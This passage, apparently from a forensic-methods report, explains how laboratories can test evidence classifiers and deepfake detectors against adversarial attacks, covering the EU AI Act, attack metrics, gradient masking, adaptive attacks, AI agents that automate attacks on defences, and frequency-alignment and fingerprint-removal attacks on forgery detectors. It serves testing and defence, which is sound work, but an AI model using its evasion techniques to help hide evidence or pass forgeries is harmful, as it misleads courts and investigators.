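Unlike the forensic standards, the European Union's AI Act names adversarial examples. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model err. The provider, usually the developer, is mainly responsible for meeting these requirements and must also tell users what level of robustness its tests support. A laboratory can ask for that information before buying a product.

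An evidence classifier's use determines whether the duty covers it. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help police evaluate the reliability of evidence, which would plausibly cover an authenticity detector. It also includes remote biometric identification, which can cover face matching. It is less clear whether the duty covers a program that only sorts photos for a person to review, partly because the Act exempts some systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks.

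The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The National Law Review reported the change that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Article 15 does not specify an attack, a budget or a pass mark, so a developer could run a weak attack and describe the product as robust. Cinà and colleagues cite the Act as one reason for better tests and warn against using ready-made attacks without checking them, especially for regulatory purposes.

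### Letting the defence choose the test

A laboratory or developer that designs a test decides which failures to look for. In *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022) propose giving the defence that choice. They use "adversarial" mainly in the legal sense, referring to the US system in which defence lawyers have a duty to probe the prosecution's evidence. Their method selects the inputs most relevant to a case and does not require perturbing them.

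The proposal has a short formal definition. Let A be the tool, Q a distribution of inputs, such as DNA mixtures from two people, and F a family of such distributions. A function check(A, Q) returns "pass" or "fail", for example by comparing the error rate on Q with a limit. The tool passes if

check(A, Q) = pass for every Q in F.

The defence chooses both the family of distributions, F, and the check. One failure is enough, so the tool has to perform acceptably even on the worst distribution in F, however good its average is. Abebe and colleagues imagine a DNA program that is right for 99 percent of mixtures but always wrong for a defendant whose sample is in the other 1 percent.

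The main example is probabilistic genotyping software. It estimates how much more probable the crime-scene DNA would be if the defendant, rather than a random unrelated person, had contributed to it. More than 20 factors affect its performance, including the number of contributors and the amount of DNA. In a 2016 case, two leading programs reached different conclusions about the same sample.

Suppose a sample contains 100 to 200 picograms of DNA from two people, in a ratio between 2:1 and 4:1, and the laboratory used a particular manufacturer's equipment. The defence could choose three sets of two-person mixtures for F, one that matches the amount of DNA, one that matches the equipment and one that matches the ratio. It would take the mixtures from existing validation studies, where the true contributors are known, and might measure error by the rate at which the program wrongly includes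 an innocent person. If too few mixtures match to estimate that rate with confidence, the program fails the check.

The same reasoning applies to evidence classifiers. Abebe and colleagues mention a hypothetical program that looks for a person in video. If the alleged crime happened at night, the defence could test the program on night footage. In the handgun case, the seller's lawyer might care most about helpful evidence that the classifier misses, such as chats in which someone else arranges the sales.

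A strict rule of this kind can fail a sound tool by chance. If the defence chooses 20 independent sets and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly failing the tool, the tool will fail at least one about 64 percent of the time. Real sets overlap, which lowers the figure, but a court would still need a way to allow for chance failures. Abebe and colleagues acknowledge that very specific families could rule out all statistical software, and they leave open what should happen when the prosecution contests the defence's choices. They expect the rules of evidence to exclude irrelevant tests. They have not tried the method on a real product.

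Access is the most immediate obstacle to testing. Some vendors invoke trade secrets against defence requests or refuse research licences to independent scientists. In one case, the maker of the genotyping program TrueAllele at first offered the defence only a read-only view of the source code on an iPad, with pen and paper for notes. Even with full access to the source code, somebody would have to run the program on known samples to measure its error rate. Published studies do not fully replace such tests, because the company's chief executive co-authored seven of the eight TrueAllele validation studies in a NIST review and was thanked in the eighth for his comments.

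Most defence lawyers also need an outside expert, and US law is unclear about when a poor defendant has a right to one at public expense. Abebe and colleagues suggest that academics prepare general affidavits and testing software that lawyers can reuse, and that governments pay for technical staff in public defenders' offices. Judges could protect trade secrets with orders limiting who may see the material. A forensic laboratory could also keep the version of the classifier it used in the case and run the defence's chosen files through it.

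## Measuring the result and checking that the test was strong enough

The same test results can look mild or alarming depending on how the tester counts. Suppose a laboratory runs 200 photos of handguns through its image-sorting program, which flags 190 of them. The tester then uses surrogate models to perturb all 200 photos at ε = 8/255. The program now flags 38, all of them among the original 190.

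The attack success rate leaves out the ten photos that the program missed from the start:

(190 − 38) / 190 = 152/190 = 80%.

Recall is the share of all relevant items that the program finds. It falls from 190/200, or 95 percent, to 38/200, or 19 percent. If the alteration does not cause the program to flag any photo that it missed before, the two measures are linked:

recall under attack = original recall × (1 − attack success rate) = 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19.

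Dividing the number of photos missed after the attack by all 200 photos would give a success rate of 81 percent, which is nearly right only because the program missed few photos before the attack. If another program found 100 of the 200 photos before an attack and 90 after it, the attack success rate would be 10 percent, but the wrong formula would give 55 percent.

### Which measure answers which question

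| A laboratory's question | Measure | In the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the evidence would we still find? | Recall under attack | 19% |
| How often does the attack hide something that the program can normally recognise? | Attack success rate | 80% |
| Would an examiner notice the alteration? | Size of change, with a check by eye | At most 8 steps per colour value |
| How much access would an attacker need? | Query count | One query per photo |
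| Is this program, or this release, better than another? | Detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate | 19%, with 2% of harmless photos flagged |

A query count should include the failures. Suppose a search limited to 5,000 queries succeeds on 40 of 100 photos, with a median of 600 queries for those 40. Reporting only "600 queries" leaves out the 60 photos on which the search used all 5,000 queries and failed. It is clearer to give the share of photos hidden from the classifier within 100, 1,000 and 5,000 queries. Similarly, the tester can report the attack success rate at several values of ε.

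The last measure in the table prevents a developer from improving recall simply by flagging more of everything. The tester chooses a false-positive rate, such as 2 percent, and sets the threshold so that the program flags that share of unaltered harmless photos. The detection rate is the share of altered handgun photos that score at or above that threshold. Suppose a new release flags 110 of the 200 altered photos, up from 38, but also flags 20 percent of harmless ones. On the phone in the earlier example, that would mean 7,980 false matches instead of 798. If the tester raises the threshold until the rate returns to 2 percent, the new release might find only 44 altered photos, which would mean that most of the apparent improvement came from a lower threshold.

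A tester who has run several attacks must also decide how to combine the results. Suppose heavy darkening hides 12 photos that the perturbation left visible. Counting a photo as hidden if either attack works gives 164 of 190, or 86 percent. This figure fits an attacker who has a copy of the program and can pick the best edit for each photo. A suspect without a copy has to choose an edit in advance, so the separate rates for each attack describe that case better.

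An average across attacks can hide a serious weakness. *Auto-ART* reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness on leading research models when the tests include attacks under several norms. It also describes a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. Against the worst attack, the models did worse than random guessing.

### What the sample can support

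Another 200 photos would give a slightly different result. For 152 successes in 190 attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is about 74 to 85 percent, which is precise enough to show that the program has a serious problem.

A test in which every attack fails is easy to misread, because the attack's true success rate may still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance that the attack fails in all of 300 independent attempts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5 percent when p is about 1 percent. So if the attack fails on all 300 photos, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This upper limit is roughly 3/n for n attempts, so with only 30 photos it is about 10 percent.

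The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 300 photos came from 30 bursts of ten nearly identical shots, and each burst succeeded or failed together, the test would contain only about 30 independent attempts. Photos of different guns, taken in different rooms with different phones, give a more useful sample than the same number of photos taken in one afternoon.

A larger sample does not make the attack stronger. The limit of 1 percent applies only to the attacks the tester tried, on photos like those in the sample, and a better attack might succeed on most of those photos. Only a mathematical guarantee, such as the one randomised smoothing gives within a stated budget, covers untried attacks.

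### How a weak test gives false assurance

Gradient masking is probably the best-studied cause of results that look too good. Suppose the developer of the invented 10,000-pixel classifier adds a step that rounds every pixel to one of 16 grey levels, spaced 17 apart on the scale from 0 to 255. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters its rounded value, so nearly all the slopes are zero. Projected gradient descent then has no direction to follow, so the tester records that the pistol photo withstood an attack at ε = 8/255.

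The rounding has not made the classifier harder to fool. The tester can compute the slopes at the rounded photo as if there were no rounding, then move each original pixel by 8 steps as before. About 8 in 17 pixels cross into the next grey level and shift by 17 steps, while the rest do not shift. The average shift is still 8 steps, so the logit again falls by about 3.14 and the program misses the pistol.

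Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this method backward pass differentiable approximation. If g is a clean-up step that changes the picture only slightly, so that g(x) ≈ x, and f is the classifier, then

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x).

The attack still uses the real clean-up step to compute each score, and ignores it only when computing slopes. When the researchers replaced the step in both calculations, the attack became far weaker or failed completely against some defences.

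They describe two other ways a defence can obscure its gradients. If it alters each picture at random, the attack should average over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation. If it processes the picture through a long loop, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow uncontrollably. The attacker can then search only among pictures that the loop would leave unchanged, so there is no need to compute gradients through it.

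The team examined nine defences that researchers had presented in 2018 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The developers claimed that all nine could withstand white-box attacks, and seven of the defences relied on obscured gradients. The new attacks reduced accuracy to between 0 and 9 percent for six of those seven, and to 55 percent for the seventh. The network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples did not rely on obscured gradients and still classified 47 percent of altered photos correctly.

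Randomised defences have caused the same problem more recently. Diffusion purification uses an image generator to add noise to a picture and then rebuild it, to try to remove any perturbation. According to *Auto-ART*, researchers found in 2025 that earlier tests had used incorrect gradients and too few random runs. Once they corrected both, the apparent robustness collapsed, even for versions that took a majority vote over several runs. *Auto-ART* recommends at least 50 runs.

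Stopping the search too early and using faulty attack code, both covered earlier, also give false assurance. Cinà and colleagues also warn against attacking a different model from the one in use.

### Warning signs

Five results suggest that an attack is failing for reasons other than the model's strength. Athalye and colleagues compiled them for white-box tests:

- An attack with one step succeeds more often than an attack with many. The longer search has probably got stuck.
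- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack. A tester who can see the model can also do anything that an outsider can, so extra access should never reduce the success rate.
- Random changes fool the model on photos where the gradient search found nothing. The researchers suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
- A much larger budget barely raises the success rate.
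- Success does not approach 100 percent as the budget grows without limit.

The tester can easily check for the last sign at ε = 128/255, which lets an attacker turn any photo into a plain grey rectangle, where neither a classifier nor a person can recognise a pistol. If the classifier doesn't flag the grey rectangle but the search still fails to hide some photos at that budget, the search is faulty.

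Suppose a white-box search hides 12 percent of the handgun photos at ε = 8/255, 14 percent at 32/255 and 15 percent at 128/255, while Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, hides 40 percent at 8/255. The laboratory should repair the white-box attack and, in the meantime, report the program's weakness as at least 40 percent, not 12 percent. With a closed product, the tester can still compare random changes with a guided search and check that success rises with the budget.

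A defence that shows none of these signs may still mask its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test. Standard attacks can also miss adversarial examples when gradients are masked. *Auto-ART* cites an attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. That attack was designed for a subtler kind of masking, in which one part of the loss dominates the gradient.

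### Attacks that take the defence into account

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence being tested. For example, if a forensic program compresses every picture before classifying it, an adaptive attack searches for perturbations that survive the compression.

Accuracy can be much lower when an attack allows for the defence than when it ignores it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple ways of cleaning up altered images on web-shop pages that AI agents had to read. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy was 40.0 percent against an attack that ignored the compression and 8.3 percent against one that allowed for it. With random noise, the figures were 39.6 and 12.1 percent. The sample was small, but the confidence intervals for compression, 28.3 to 51.7 percent and 1.7 to 16.7 percent, do not overlap.

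A test can include an adaptive attack and still be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen defences from three leading conferences. Almost all the developers had tried adaptive attacks, yet the team got past every defence and reduced its accuracy to well below the claimed figure. Most of the defences added no robustness. The team contacted all the developers, and everyone who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

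Many of the developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others left a clean-up step out of the attack, or added terms to the loss that made the search harder. The team's own attacks were consistently simpler, usually ordinary gradient descent with a better loss. For defences with many parts, attacking the one or two that mattered was often enough.

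Some developers chose a loss that did not measure whether the attack succeeded, so even a perfect search would fail. A tester would make the same mistake by lowering only the "weapon" score of a program with several categories.

One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, kept only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and set the others to zero. A slight change to the picture altered which outputs were kept, so the score changed abruptly and the gradient was useless for guiding an attack. Tramèr and colleagues recommend trying other search methods in such cases, including attacks that use only scores or labels.

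### AI agents that look for attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. Language models have since weakened that conclusion. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023), GPT-4 wrote all the code for an attack on a recently published defence, which was no more robust than an undefended model. But a human expert chose the approach and guided GPT-4 throughout.

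*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured what AI agents can do without that guidance. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 cleaner versions from a self-study course. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and must write a program that alters each image by no more than a fixed amount. The agent breaks a defence if the altered images cut the model's accuracy to less than half the original value.

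The team's agent had to run the defended model, make it possible to compute gradients through it, try a one-step attack, and extend that attack to many steps. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 research defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. It mostly failed on untidy code and on steps without usable gradients. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software.

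| Published | System | Course exercises broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| July 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| July 2025 | Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The July figures come from the conference version, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). No scores for newer models appear to be public as of October 2026, and the project's page of recorded runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists nothing later than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so the best current systems would probably score above 37 percent.

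Later studies tested attacks on language models. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and it recommends making such automated searches the minimum standard for testing a defence. That result does not show how well agents would break defences for image classifiers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that human experts still routinely got past language-model defences that had withstood automated attacks.

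Following written instructions is easier than finding a new attack. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave agents a medical prediction model and a detailed specification for a security audit, including a one-step gradient attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 of their runs correctly, and the older GPT-4o completed 11. One of GPT-4o's failures was an arithmetic error in the final score, so a laboratory that delegates a routine test to an agent should recompute the totals.

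A developer with the source code can cheaply add an agent to a test. In the March 2025 study, an attempt cost between about $0.50 and $4 per defence. Anyone can confirm a success by running the altered pictures through the tool. A failure is weak evidence of robustness, since the agent may have been unable to run the code. A laboratory with a closed product would have to give an agent a black-box task, which *AutoAdvExBench* does not measure.

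### What a test report must state

A developer can describe the invented test as "80 percent attack success" or as "the program still detected 38 altered photos". Readers can interpret either phrase only if the report also gives the original counts. To rely on a test, they need the frozen settings, software versions, errors and exclusions from the test record. They also need to know:

- which categories counted as a detection;
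- the threat model, including whether the attacker could see the tool's outputs;
- where the test pictures came from, how many there were, and how similar they were to each other;
- the number of relevant items found before and after each attack, with confidence intervals, and the false-positive rate on harmless items;
- the norm and budget, the numbers of steps, restarts and queries, and how the tester chose them;
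- which defences the product contains, and how the tester adapted the attacks to them;
- the results of the checks for a failing attack, including the success rate at very large budgets;
- which attacks the tester tried without success;
- attacks and types of evidence that the test did not cover.

A complete report can still describe a poor test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives researchers a checklist of common flaws, but warns that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item. An independent reviewer who has the altered files and the attack code can look for a stronger attack.

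The summary should claim no more than the test supports. For the invented laboratory, it could read:

> At a threshold of 0.5, the program flagged 190 of 200 staged handgun photos (95 percent) and 2 percent of harmless photos. After the laboratory used public surrogate models to perturb the handgun photos at ε = 8/255, the program flagged 38 of the 200 (19 percent; 95 percent confidence interval 14 to 25 percent). The attacker in this test could not see the program's outputs. An attacker with a copy of the program might hide more of the photos from it. The laboratory did not test video or attacks designed around the program's own image processing.

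## Testing detectors of forged and AI-generated media

Detectors of forged media measure traces that people cannot see, so an examiner cannot check their results by eye as easily as they can check a "weapon" label. An attacker can disturb those traces without noticeably changing the media.

### What the detectors measure

Many detectors examine a picture's frequencies. A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, from broad changes of light to detail as fine as single pixels. In ordinary photographs, finer waves are steadily weaker, with their strength roughly following a·rᵇ, where r is the frequency and b is negative. Image generators often build a large picture by enlarging a small one, which can leave a regular grid and unusually strong high frequencies. *Frequency Bias Matters* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the average spectra of real faces and faces from two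 generators. The differences between real and generated faces were generally largest at high frequencies, and each generator had its own pattern.

Sensor noise can link a photo to a camera. Each pixel on a sensor responds to light slightly differently, so all photos from one camera share a faint pattern. A laboratory estimates this pattern by isolating the noise in many of the camera's photos and averaging it, which cancels out the scenes. It then measures how closely the noise in a disputed photo matches the pattern. In *Boon or Bane*, Klier and Baier (2026) warn that AI enhancement in recent phones makes this method less reliable.

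JPEG's 8-by-8-pixel blocks also leave traces. If someone pastes an object from one JPEG photo into another, the object's original block grid may not line up with the second photo's grid.

A generator fingerprint is a pattern that recurs in the output of one image generator. *Methods and Trends in Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2025) describes software that correlates a picture's pattern with the fingerprint of each candidate generator and reports the closest match. *Ghosts Beneath Textures* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) combined 5,000 pictures from each generator to make such patterns visible.

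Averaging 5,000 pictures reduces their random differences about 70-fold, but a detector usually has to judge a single picture. The trace used for detection is weak in one picture compared with the scene, and much of it lies in the fine detail that compression and resizing discard. An attacker can also alter the trace freely, whereas someone hiding a pistol from an object classifier has to leave the pistol recognisable.

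### Carlini and Farid's attacks of 2020

Carlini and Farid gave the standard early demonstration of adversarial examples against these detectors. Their main target was a neural network that other researchers had trained on 720,000 pictures, half real and half generated by ProGAN. The network also recognised pictures from ten other generators, even after blurring or JPEG compression.

Carlini and Farid measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher "fake" score s than a randomly chosen genuine picture:

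AUC = P(s(fake) > s(genuine)).

A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector gives the genuine picture a higher "fake" score than the fake one in most pairs. At 0.22, this happens in 78 of 100 pairs. Reversing the verdicts would help only if an attacker had altered every fake, because a reversed detector would accept unaltered fakes as genuine.

| Attack | Access to the detector | What changes | AUC before | AUC after |
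|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest pixels | White-box | Chosen pixels, by one step out of 255 | Not given for this attack | Not given; half of the fakes pass with 1% of pixels changed, 89.7% with 4% |
| Strongest effect within a limit | White-box | 40% of pixels, by one step | 0.966 | 0.27 |
| The same, with a looser limit | White-box | Every pixel, by one step | 0.966 | 0.0005 |
| Universal patch | White-box | A visible patch of 24 by 24 pixels, the same on every picture | 0.966 | 0.085 |
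| Generator settings | White-box | One of the generator's inputs, before it makes the picture | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Transfer | Black-box | Pixels, by one step, chosen with a surrogate | 0.96 | 0.22 |

For the first attack, the researchers set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 5 percent of genuine pictures. They first searched for the smallest L2 change that would work. A change of 0.02 let half of the fakes pass, while an object classifier with the same architecture needed a change more than 16 times larger before its accuracy fell to chance. Spread over 150,528 colour values, 0.02 is about one seventy-fifth of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, so saving the picture erased the change. The researchers then limited the search to changes of one whole step, which survived saving.

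Carlini and Farid computed the patch once and could then place it on any fake. For the generator attack, they found a single value for the input that controls fine details, such as freckles, in the generator StyleGAN. New faces made with that value looked equally realistic, and the detector mostly accepted them as real. These faces have no unaltered original, so an investigator could not expose the attack by comparing two versions.

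The black-box attack used a surrogate, a weaker detector with an AUC of 0.85 that the two researchers had trained themselves. They knew that the target had been trained on ProGAN images and trained the surrogate on images from the same generator, which probably helped the attack transfer.

A second, frequency-based detector caught 99 percent of ProGAN pictures before an attack and none after the researchers changed half of the pixels by one step. These generators and detectors are now old, so the figures do not measure current products.

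Carlini and Farid also averaged the perturbations that fooled the main detector and found a regular structure aligned with JPEG's blocks. They suspected, but did not confirm, that compression traces in the training data helped distinguish genuine images from fakes. If most genuine training photos were JPEGs and most fakes were not, a detector could learn to recognise compression instead of generation. A tester can check for this by saving genuine and generated pictures in the same format and quality before comparing their scores.

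### Removing and forging generator fingerprints

Some detectors identify which AI generator made a piece of media. A removal attack stops the detector from identifying the true generator, and a forgery attack makes it identify one the attacker chose. *Smudged Fingerprints* (Yao and Juarez, 2025), a University of Edinburgh study accepted for a 2026 security conference, tested both attacks on 14 fingerprinting methods.

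The researchers used 12 generators, all trained on the same collection of faces. Three were diffusion models, the type behind many current image tools. For each method, they trained a classifier to name the generator and attacked only the pictures it identified correctly. Projected gradient descent could change each colour value by up to 0.025, or about 6 steps out of 255.

They considered three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker has the fingerprinting software. A better-informed black-box attacker knows which image generators the software can tell apart, and trains a surrogate model on images from those generators. A less-informed black-box attacker doesn't know the generators and can only try ordinary edits. The table gives the median success rate across the 14 methods, with the lowest and highest rates in brackets.

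| What the attacker does | Removal | Forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the fingerprinting software itself (best white-box attack) | 94% (31–100%) | 22% (3–100%) |
| Trains a surrogate | 74% (2–100%) | 7% (0–26%) |
| Shrinks the picture to 90% and enlarges it again | 46% (0–99%) | not tested |
| Blurs it slightly | 33% (1–91%) | not tested |
| Saves it as JPEG at quality 95 | 17% (0–48%) | not tested |

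Forgery is harder because the attacker must get an image attributed to a particular one of the 11 wrong generators. The researchers did not try to forge fingerprints with ordinary edits, which cannot be aimed at a chosen generator. In the paper, the strongest attackers have full access to the fingerprinting software but can only request pictures from the image generator. TV Technology incorrectly wrote that they had full access to the generator.

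In the University of Edinburgh's *Deepfake detection techniques vulnerable to attack, study finds*, Yao suggests that many fingerprinting methods might fail as soon as someone shares or edits a picture. The results support this for six of the 14 methods, which lost more than half of their fingerprints when pictures were resized. No method lost that many to JPEG compression at quality 95, but that setting is very mild, and a messaging app may compress pictures much more.

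The surrogate results probably overstate what a suspect could achieve. Yao and Juarez tried six step sizes on each picture and counted a success if any of them worked against the real software. A suspect who couldn't test against the real software would have to choose one step size.

Accurate methods were often vulnerable to attack. The most accurate one, adapted from the main detector in Carlini and Farid's experiments, identified the right generator for 98.5 percent of unaltered pictures. White-box attacks removed the fingerprint it relied on every time. Another method used the noise left after smoothing the picture. The surrogate attack removed only 10 percent of its fingerprints, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 67 percent.

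None of these rates measures how often a fake would pass as genuine. A picture that the software attributes to the wrong generator may still be recognisable as AI-generated, and *Smudged Fingerprints* did not test whether such pictures are.

### Attacks on newer detectors

Liu and colleagues did not add a perturbation aimed at a particular detector. They changed the fakes' frequencies to match those of real photographs. For each fake, their method finds the 50 most similar real photos and the 50 most similar fakes, then fits the curve a·rᵇ to each group. Above a chosen frequency, it rescales the fake's waves towards the real curve, approximately by the factor

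(a_real / a_fake) · r^(b_real − b_fake).

For example, if the fake's waves at some frequency are twice as strong as those in real photos, the full factor at that frequency is one half. A neural network trained to restore real photographs then removes most of the remaining differences. The attacker needs no access to the detector.

The team tested frequency alignment on 12 detectors, using small face images generated by ProGAN. Before the attack, 11 of the detectors missed less than 3 percent of the fakes. Afterwards, the 12 missed 77 percent on average, ranging from 33 percent for a detector built on a large vision-language model to 100 percent for one that used only the frequency curve. The attack also worked on detectors trained to handle ordinary processing. One of these missed 4 percent of fakes after JPEG compression but 72 percent after frequency alignment.

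The attackers had an unusual advantage because they trained their restoration network on photos from the same face collection that supplied the detectors' real training images. A forger facing an unknown detector would have to guess what kind of real photos it was trained on, and the attack might work less well. The experiment also used an old generator at a resolution of 128 by 128 pixels.

*Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026) describes a test from a 2026 contest that used a more recent generator, the image model FLUX.1-dev. Kim, Kim and Woo made 1,002 fake portraits with the model and perturbed them against 12 detectors at once, changing each colour value by at most 2 steps. Only 8 percent of the pictures got past one modern detector after conventional processing, but 97 percent did after gradient-based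 perturbation.

In the official evaluation, the pictures evaded the organisers' detectors 90 percent of the time and other contestants' detectors 58 percent of the time. The second figure is closer to what a forger could expect without knowing which product a laboratory uses. It may still exaggerate the effect of the perturbation, because the scores cover only perturbed pictures, and some detectors might have missed the unperturbed portraits too.

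Kim and colleagues also found that cropping a picture to the face weakened the attack, sometimes sharply. Within the limit of 2 steps, they could not make perturbations that worked on both the whole picture and the cropped face. This is another reason to confirm an attack in the complete product.

### New generators and deliberate attacks

A detector can miss a fake simply because it was not trained on fakes from that kind of generator. Liu and colleagues trained a network on ProGAN pictures, and it caught more than 99 percent of new ProGAN pictures but only 12 percent of unaltered StyleGAN pictures.

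Wang and colleagues assembled 364,000 pictures to compare those an AI model makes from random noise or a written description with those it makes from an existing photo, as when someone adds a gun to a photo of a real room. Seven existing detectors generally had more difficulty with the photo-based pictures. Detectors trained on one kind often failed on the other, and training on both helped only modestly. The photo-based pictures also had much weaker frequency traces, so someone who uses AI to edit a real photo may evade a frequency-based detector without trying to.

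A test can separate misses caused by an attack from misses caused by an unfamiliar generator by running every picture with and without the attack. Suppose a laboratory has 200 fakes from a generator that the detector's developer used in training and 200 from a newer one. The detector flags 190 of the first group and 60 of the second. After an attack, it still flags 76 and 30 of those. Among the fakes it originally flagged, the attack success rate is therefore 60 percent for the familiar generator and 50 percent for the new one. A tester who ran only the altered pictures from the new generator would find 170 misses and might blame the attack for all of them, although the detector had already missed 140 of those fakes before the attack.

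Detectors may fail on pictures from new generators and on perturbed pictures for the same reason. Liu and colleagues argue that detectors depend too heavily on high-frequency patterns in their training pictures, and that new generators and perturbations both change those patterns. When the team trained four networks on pictures without high frequencies, two did noticeably better on StyleGAN pictures and altered pictures, but worse on ordinary ProGAN pictures. This supports the explanation but does not establish it for all detectors. The two failures still need different repairs, because adding pictures from a new generator to the training data does not by itself protect against an attacker who adapts to the retrained detector.

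### Genuine recordings called fake

In the handgun case, the seller claims that a video of a sale is AI-generated. A detector that wrongly classifies the video as fake would support his claim. He could have tried to cause this error by perturbing the genuine recording before police seized his phone.

To make the detector call half of the genuine photographs fake, Carlini and Farid had to change just under 7 percent of the pixels by one step, which left no visible mark. Making half of the fakes pass as genuine required the same change to only 1 percent of the pixels.

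Detectors also often mistake genuine pictures for fakes when no attacker is involved. The detector that Kim and colleagues entered in the contest caught 99.4 percent of the organisers' fakes, but on two sets of genuine pictures it was right only 43 and 57 percent of the time.

The team traced much of the problem to how it had chosen a threshold. The entry combined two detectors and called a picture fake if either score exceeded 0.5. To catch more fakes, the team added a second rule, which also called a picture fake if both scores exceeded 0.04. On 5,000 fakes and 2,000 genuine pictures, this rule caught another 825 fakes and wrongly flagged another 392 genuine pictures. These additional flags covered 16.5 percent of the fakes and 19.6 percent of the genuine pictures, so the rule seemed useful only because the team had tested it on far more fakes. A tester should report the error rates for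 fakes and genuine pictures separately, so that the mix of pictures cannot hide such a problem.

Compression can make a picture look as if someone has attacked it. Kim and colleagues built a classifier to recognise perturbed pictures from how eight detectors responded to cropping. In the laboratory it had an AUC of 0.98. On the contest pictures, it wrongly reported an attack for 87 percent of those with an estimated JPEG quality below 50, and for 7 percent of those at 90 or above. A photo that has passed through several phones could therefore lead to a false accusation of tampering.

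### What a laboratory may conclude from a score

To interpret a detector's score, a laboratory needs to know how often the detector gives such scores to fakes and to genuine recordings like the one in dispute.

Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of fakes and 5 percent of genuine videos. Its likelihood ratio is then 18 (0.90/0.05), meaning that a flag is 18 times as likely for a fake as for a genuine video. If 10 of every 100 disputed videos are fake, the detector flags on average 9 fakes and 4.5 genuine videos, so about two thirds of the flagged videos are fake. If only 1 in 100 is fake, about 15 percent of the flagged videos are fake.

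An attack that hides fakes mainly weakens the value of an unflagged result as evidence. Without an attack, a genuine video is 9.5 times as likely as a fake to go unflagged (0.95/0.10). If an attack lets 77 percent of fakes through, as frequency alignment did on average, the ratio falls to about 1.2 (0.95/0.77), and the absence of a flag is almost useless to the court. A flag would still be evidence that the video is fake, since a fake would be 4.6 times as likely as a genuine video to be flagged (0.23/0.05), provided that nobody has perturbed a genuine recording to trigger the flag.

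A laboratory can report what it measured without claiming to have settled authenticity. For the disputed video, it might write:

> The detector flagged this video. In the laboratory's tests on phone videos compressed by the same messaging app, it flagged 90 percent of videos from four generators and 5 percent of genuine ones. The laboratory did not test other generators or videos altered to mislead the detector.

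If the detector does not flag the video, the laboratory should report only that it found no sign of AI generation, not that the video is genuine. Either result needs support from evidence that does not depend on the same traces, such as a copy on a buyer's phone, the seller's location records or footage from another camera. If the laboratory has no test results for similar material, it should probably treat the score only as a reason to investigate further. This caution applies especially to video and sound, because most of the experiments described here used still pictures, many of faces.

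### Whether a breakable detector still makes forgery harder

Despite their results, Carlini and Farid argue that a detector is useful even if a committed attacker can defeat it, because it makes a convincing fake harder and slower to produce. They cite a 17-year-old who invented a candidate for the US Congress and used a generated portrait on the candidate's Twitter account. A detector could have stopped him, though they concede that this is a low standard.

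The amount of work a detector adds for an attacker depends on the attack. Carlini and Farid's perturbations took less than 0.1 seconds per picture, and their patch, once made, took no further computation. Resizing a picture is easy, and it defeated some fingerprinting methods almost every time. An app could make more difficult attacks almost as easy.

Not knowing the detector is a more serious obstacle for a forger. Kim and colleagues had expert knowledge, a dozen detectors to practise on and a server with four powerful graphics processors, yet other contestants' detectors still caught about 42 percent of their pictures. Attacks may also leave new traces. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) tested six ways of removing watermarks, the hidden signals that some generators embed in their pictures. Detectors trained on each method's output could tell the processed pictures from clean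 ones. This helps mainly against methods the laboratory already knows, because the detectors learned from examples of them.

The argument therefore supports using a detector to find fakes that an investigator might otherwise accept, but not to confirm that a recording is authentic. Carlini and Farid warn that a fake gains credibility if it passes the detector, and the forgers who make the greatest effort are the most likely to get a fake past it.

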